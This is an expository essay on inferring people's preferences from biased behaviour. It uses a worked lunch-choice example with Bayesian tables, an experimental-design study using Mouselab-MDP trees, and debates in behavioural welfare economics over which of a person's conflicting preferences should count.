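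According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult. Chan and colleagues report that learning the biases had very limited benefit over assuming softmax, and that Shah and colleagues attributed this to their deep-learning model, which was more brittle than exact planning. This is an early result from one method, and a better learned planner might help more. Chan and colleagues found a large gap between assuming softmax and assuming the correct bias, so the potential gain could be large.

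A more limited option is for researchers to specify the types of bias and let the program learn their strength. The simulations by Chan and colleagues give this some support, because the right type with the wrong strength often did better than softmax. Researchers can also give the program several possible types at once, as Steinhardt and Evans did with Alice's nine days. Adding hyperbolic discounting to the possibilities kept the program from inferring with near certainty that she didn't care about the task.

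## How the corrections compare: one detour, several explanations

A program that allows for several types of bias has to choose between them when someone ends up in an unexpected place. Suppose Clara tells a colleague that she is going to the vegetarian cafe for a late lunch. She takes the short route and ends up eating donuts. Four explanations fit:

- She had a false belief. When she passed the donut shop it was just after two, and she thought the cafe had stopped serving. It serves until three.
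- She is a naive hyperbolic discounter, like Alice, and gave in at the door.
- She planned only part of the way. She knows that the cafe takes only cash, but she didn't think about paying until she reached the donut shop, which takes cards.
- Her choices are noisy, and this was a slip.

Unless her choice was random, she preferred the cafe when she set out. But depending on the explanation, a program designed to help her might tell her the opening hours, point out a route that avoids the donut shop, or remind her to bring cash.

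| Explanation | What the model holds fixed | What it infers | Computing cost | Evidence behind the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Efficient planning, no discounting | Utilities and starting belief | High, because the plan has to cover every belief she might hold | Observers' ratings of simulated walks; small studies of game players and robot raters |
| Naive discounting | The hyperbolic shape of the curve | Utilities, k and α | High beyond small grids, because her imagined choices change with the delay | Observers' explanations of simulated walks; estimates from health decisions |
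| Short planning | The list of goals and the search method | The goal and her partial plan | Moderate, because the program extends plans only as needed | A few players whose goals the researchers knew; observers' judgements |
| Random noise | Correct beliefs and a full plan | Utilities and α | Low on small maps, very high in large puzzles | Observers' ratings in simple mazes; simulations in which it misreads repeated errors |

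The evidence doesn't show which models are better, because it comes from different kinds of tests. In the gem puzzle, researchers knew the players' goals, whereas the food-truck studies measure only agreement with observers. The health estimates are based on real choices but depend on assumptions about what people knew.

Clara may also have more than one of these problems. The program by Evans and colleagues can allow for several at once, but then more combinations fit the same walk, so the observer needs better evidence to choose between them.

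### A second lunch

Suppose the colleague now tells Clara when the cafe closes and gives her ten minutes to think before she leaves. She again sets out for the cafe and ends up at the donut shop. The likelihoods in this table are illustrative, and the four explanations start with equal odds.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Likelihood of donuts again | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
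| False belief | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| Naive discounting | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.50 |
| Short planning | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.13 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.31 |

The products add up to 0.4, and dividing each by 0.4 gives the last column. The probability of naive discounting has doubled. Noise has also become more likely, even though the second lunch doesn't look especially random, because the noise explanation gave donuts a probability of one half, which is higher than false belief or short planning gave.

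If Clara had reached the cafe instead, false belief would have risen to 0.38 and short planning to 0.33, while naive discounting would have fallen to 0.08 and noise to 0.21. The observer would then have good reason to think the colleague's help had worked, but wouldn't know whether the opening hours or the extra time had made the difference.

The colleague could instead change one thing at a time, or change nothing and watch again. He could also test for temptation by offering her both meals, prepaid and delivered to her desk, so that opening hours and cash don't matter. On one day she would place a binding order at nine for two o'clock, and on another she would choose at two with both meals in front of her. A naive discounter should choose the cafe's meal when ordering at nine, but the donuts when choosing at two.

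The next table gives illustrative probabilities for each test. The last column shows the expected information gain, which is how much the result reduces the observer's uncertainty on average. A test that can't distinguish the explanations scores 0, and one that always identifies the right explanation scores 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4.

| Test | Result | False belief | Naive discounting | Short planning | Noise | Expected information gain |
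|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the lunch unchanged | Donuts again | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Tell her the opening hours | Donuts again | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Give her time to think | Donuts again | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Tell her and give her time | Donuts again | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Compare orders in advance and on the spot | Cafe in advance, donuts on the spot | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

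For example, if Clara gets both kinds of help, seeing her choose donuts reduces the observer's uncertainty by 0.24, and seeing her visit the cafe reduces it by 0.12. The observer expects donuts 40% of the time, so the average reduction is 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.12, or about 0.17. With these numbers, telling Clara the opening hours without giving her extra time is slightly more informative than doing both, though it may be less useful to her.

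Repeating the lunch is the weakest test. If she eats donuts on five more days, the probability of noise falls to 0.03, but the other explanations stay equally likely, at 0.32 each. A longer record would help only if the errors changed over time. For example, most people don't forget their cash every day for a month, whereas a wrong belief about closing time can last until she happens to walk as far as the cafe.

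After the second lunch, the main uncertainty is between naive discounting and noise. If Clara then orders the cafe's meal in advance and takes donuts on the spot, the probability of naive discounting rises from 0.50 to 0.79.

The colleague would learn less by asking Clara whether she would pay for a binding order. If Clara is naive, she expects to keep to her plan anyway and, like the naive household with the bed net, sees no reason to pay. So her refusal doesn't rule out temptation, though paying would be good evidence that she is prone to temptation and knows it.

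None of these tests can distinguish naive discounting from a change of preference that Clara would defend. Perhaps in the morning she likes the idea of vegetables, but by lunch she likes donuts better. Both accounts predict the same orders and differ only on whether the donuts were a mistake.

### Choosing the test before seeing the behaviour

Researchers can use the same calculation to design an experiment. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that best reveal how far ahead a person plans and how much they remember.

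They used Mouselab-MDP, a task in which the player sees a tree of branching paths. Each point on the tree hides a reward of −4, −2, 2 or 4. The player can click on points to reveal their rewards, losing 1 each time, and then chooses a path from the root to the end of a branch. The clicks give the observer evidence about planning that the final path alone would not.

The researchers simulated players who looked 1, 2 or 3 steps ahead and remembered the last 2 or 5 rewards they had uncovered. For each tree, they generated behaviour from all six combinations, used Bayes' rule to infer the combination from that behaviour, and averaged the reduction in uncertainty. The trees in this test split in two at each point and differed only in depth.

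| Depth of the tree | Expected information gain (at most 1.79) | Both settings inferred correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.32 | 80% |
| 5 | 1.40 | 88% |

On the smallest tree, all the simulated players behaved almost identically, so the program could do no better than guess among the six combinations. On the largest tree, it usually got both settings right using the same method of inference, so the improvement came from changing only the task.

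The best task also depends on what the experimenter wants. Deeper trees generally gave more information in total, but trees of depth 3 or 4 gave the most per click, which matters if participants get tired. For inferring planning depth alone, a tree of depth 6 gave the most information.

Calculating the information gain exactly requires a lot of simulation, so Dubey and colleagues also trained a neural network to estimate it. The network ranked the four trees in the right order, but it was much worse at inferring the players' settings. On the deepest tree, it got both settings right only 46% of the time. An experimenter could use the network to choose a task, then do the exact calculation on the data.

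A much simpler rule, choosing the largest tree, also ranked the four trees correctly. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the small set of options. They expect their method to be more useful where size is a poor guide, but they haven't shown this yet.

One of their results also has a less interesting explanation. Inference from the smallest tree correctly identified players with the shortest planning horizon and smallest memory every time, which they take as a sign that small tasks can reveal simple strategies. But a program that always guessed this combination would also be right every time for those players and wrong for everyone else, which would produce exactly the 17% in the table.

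The experiment had no human participants and the program knew the rewards, so it shows how to find tasks that reveal planning limits when preferences are known. Clara's colleague would have to infer her preferences too, and his options include giving her information and changing when she chooses. Dubey and colleagues suggest choosing each new task based on what earlier ones revealed, but leave this to future work.

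### What each model counts as a mistake

Suppose the tests leave little doubt that Clara is a naive discounter. A program that advises her still has to determine which of her preferences to act on.

This is less of a problem if she has the closing time wrong. The program can tell her the right time and see what she does. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, explains why this correction respects her judgement. In his example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears. She takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. If she looked inside, she would take the apples.

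Bernheim calls Norma's choice between boxes an indirect judgement, because she cares about the boxes only for what they contain. Her preference among the fruits is a direct judgement about what she wants for its own sake. He argues that research on human error gives reason to doubt many indirect judgements but no direct ones. An economist who thinks Norma should like pears better disagrees with her but has no evidence that she is wrong.

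Clara's belief about the closing time is like Norma's belief about the yellow box. Forgetting about cash is similar, since Clara knows the relevant fact and would use it if she thought about it. But the mathematics doesn't always separate overlooking an outcome from not caring about it, because a person who looks only a few steps ahead has the same discount function as someone who cares about nothing beyond that point. Giving Clara more time helps distinguish the two, because she may notice a later outcome she had overlooked, but she will make the same choice if she doesn't care about it.

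When Clara gives in to temptation at the donut shop's door, she has all the relevant facts. She knows the cafe is open, has cash with her, and knows she will regret the donuts, but she gives the regret half the weight she gives the pleasure. Evans and colleagues still count the cafe as her preference because it has the higher total utility without discounting. That is a value judgement about which weights should count. Skalse and Abate note that when preferences change over time, there is no longer an unambiguous sense in which one plan is better than another.

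A naive person like Clara makes one factual mistake: she expects to walk past the donut shop. Correcting it makes her sophisticated, like Beth. But if every route to the cafe passes a donut shop, Beth goes straight to the nearest one. In that case, correcting Clara's belief gets her donuts sooner, even though the cafe still has the higher undiscounted total. So we can't justify a program that steers her to the cafe just by saying that she would choose it if she were informed.

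### The case for the long-run preference

Economists often judge a present-biased person's choices by the long-run criterion, which removes the extra weight she gives to the present and keeps the rest of her preferences. Under β–δ discounting, this means setting β to 1. When δ is also 1, the result is the undiscounted total that Evans and colleagues use.

An example from Laibson shows what the criterion measures. A person chooses how much effort e to put into a task. The effort costs ½e² at once and brings a benefit of e later, and δ is 1. If she plans it in advance, she discounts both by β, so she maximises

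β × (−½e² + e)

This is highest at e = 1, whatever β is. On the day itself, she discounts only the benefit and maximises

−½e² + βe

This is highest at e = β. With a β of ½, she does half the work she had planned. The full effort is worth 0.5 by the long-run criterion and half the effort is worth 0.375, so she loses 0.125 by abandoning the plan.

The main argument for this criterion is that the person applies it herself on every day but one. Whenever she is asked ahead of time how much to do on Friday, she chooses e = 1. The same is roughly true under hyperbolic discounting. With Alice's numbers and k = 1, a person choosing between meals 30 steps away values the cafe at 0.30 and the donuts at 0.01.

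People sometimes act on the long-run preference too. Strotz gave up interest to have his salary paid in instalments, and the smoker in the first section regrets smoking. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, an article on how to judge choices that may be mistaken, describes Pamela Harston, who is eligible for a tax credit and has long thought that she will apply next month. The article suggests that she is plausibly making a mistake, and a program that helped her apply today does not seem to violate any preference of hers.

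The criterion also lets researchers make definite estimates, such as how much families lost by not investing enough in bed nets. Without such a standard, researchers could still predict what families would do under a different policy, but they couldn't calculate a single figure for how much better off those families would be.

Laibson's example can also be judged from the person's point of view on the day, when half the effort is worth 0.125 to her and the full effort is worth 0. By that standard, she loses 0.125 if she is held to the plan, the same amount she loses by the long-run criterion if she abandons it. In this example, the two losses are equal for every value of β, at ½(1 − β)², so their size gives no reason to prefer one standard to the other.

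### Choices that disagree

Bernheim and Antonio Rangel object to resolving such conflicts by asking the person which of her choices should count. Clara will probably favour the cafe if we ask her in the morning, but she may well favour donuts if we ask her at the donut shop. Each answer is another choice made from one of the two standpoints, so it can't settle which standpoint has authority, and asking which answer should count raises the same problem.

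The number of days on which she prefers the cafe doesn't settle it either, because she makes all those choices at a distance from the donuts. If the dispute is about whether distance makes her judgement better or worse, more choices made at a distance can't resolve it.

Their own rule relies only on choices that agree. It ranks one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Before applying the rule, an analyst can leave out choices based on a misunderstanding, such as Norma's choice of the yellow box. If the remaining choices still conflict, the rule gives no ranking. If someone would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how she is asked, Bernheim concludes only that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

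For Clara, the rule doesn't rank the cafe against the donuts, but it can still limit what a program should do. Suppose that in the morning she would pay up to $4 to have the cafe's meal instead of donuts, and at the donut shop she would pay up to $2 to have donuts instead of the cafe's meal. Steering her to the cafe is worth between −$2 and $4 to her. A service that charged $5 for this would make her worse off from either standpoint, while a free one might help or harm her.

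This avoids taking sides, but a program that orders her lunch has to choose a meal. Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst make stronger assumptions if he states them openly. For instance, he could count only decisions that settle a whole plan at one time. The best plan is then the one she prefers at the start, which is close to the answer the long-run criterion gives. He still has to justify ignoring the decisions she makes along the way.

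Bernheim also thinks people probably don't carry around a complete set of preferences. In his view, they combine the many aspects of an experience into one judgement only when they have to choose or answer a question. If he is right, Clara has no single utility function for a program to discover. The program could still learn to predict her orders in the morning and at the counter, but neither set of orders would reveal a more basic preference.

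### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object more broadly to attempts to recover a person's true preferences by removing the effects of psychological error, an approach that the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. They quote Thaler and Sunstein, who describe bad decisions as ones people would not make with full attention and "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and complete self-control". Thaler and Sunstein thus treat ignorance, short planning and temptation as obstacles to the same underlying preference.

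According to Infante and colleagues, this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that produces errors. The inner agent has the person's real preferences, but proponents assume it is rational without offering a psychological account of how it works.

In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Hunger explains the difference but doesn't show whether an apple or a Mars bar is the right choice.

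This result also complicates the long-run criterion. Both groups chose a week ahead, when present bias should have had little effect, yet they chose differently. Clara's order at nine in the morning may depend on whether she has had breakfast. A program that takes her advance choice as her true preference would then need a rule for which advance choice to use.

In another experiment, students who already owned a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at only $3.12. The difference doesn't tell us which price is too high or too low. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are easier to identify. If two companies sell the same electricity, we can safely assume that a customer would rather pay less, so choosing the more expensive company is a mistake. That judgment relies on an objective ranking of the prices, and there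 is no such ranking for apples and Mars bars.

Hausman published a reply to this critique, and Infante and colleagues responded in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), where they acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticised. They had already noted in the original paper that he supports preference purification for measuring welfare but has serious reservations about using it to steer people's behaviour.

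*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification by separating procedural rationality, which is how well a person reasons, from structural rationality, which is whether her attitudes fit together. An analyst can then ask what Clara would prefer if her preferences were coherent, without supposing that a perfect reasoner lives inside her. This is a good answer to the charge of bad psychology. But coherence alone doesn't pick out one preference, since Clara could become coherent by giving up either the cafe or the donuts, and a student could value the mug at $3.12 or $7.12 in both situations.

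Thoma (2020) finds the critique of purified preferences powerful, but argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework can withstand it. Sugden prefers to judge policies by the opportunities they give people, whatever they turn out to want. A program built on this idea would make sure Clara could reach both the cafe and the donut shop, and leave the choice to her. That would suit someone who changes her mind, but not Beth, who walks further to avoid having donuts as an option.

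### People who would rather not know

Correcting ignorance seems easier because people can confirm the correction themselves. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* describes a man named Lancaster who doesn't know how many calories are in the food he orders, and suggests he is plausibly making a mistake. If he would order something else after reading the calorie counts, a program could treat the new order as his real preference.

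But suppose a diner asks for a menu without calories because the numbers would spoil her meal. Her enjoyment from eating a burger is worth 10, and the later harm to her health is 2. Knowing the calories would reduce her enjoyment by 4. A salad is worth 7 to her either way.

| Meal | If she doesn't know the calories | If she knows |
|---|---|---|
| Burger | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 |
| Salad | 7 | 7 |

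She would choose the salad if she were informed, but she is better off eating the burger without knowing. A program that orders her informed choice therefore leaves her worse off by 1. The usual test assumes that being informed does her no harm, but here it changes the value of the meal. In Bernheim's terms, her wish not to know may be a direct judgement about the kind of lunch she wants.

She could also be wrong about the harm. If it is 5 instead of 2, the burger is worth only 5 to her even when she doesn't know the calories, so the salad is better. Whether she benefits from not knowing therefore depends on what she has chosen not to find out. A program that knew the calories could order the salad without telling her why, but it would be overriding her choice using information she had declined.

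Refusing information can also be a form of procrastination. Suppose a woman has a letter with a medical test result. Opening it causes her 4 units of distress today and brings a benefit of 6 later, and her β is 0.5. Opening it now is worth −4 + 0.5 × 6 = −1, so she leaves it. Opening it next month is worth 0.5 × (−4 + 6) = 1, so she plans to do it then. If she is naive, she may make the same plan every month. Her ignorance is real, but it results from the same conflict between present and future as in the example of Clara's donuts.

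Before she takes a test, the program could ask her whether she wants her doctor to phone with the result. If she refuses even then, she has probably decided she would rather not know. If she agrees but then, when the doctor calls, asks him not to tell her, the program again has to decide which of her preferences to follow.
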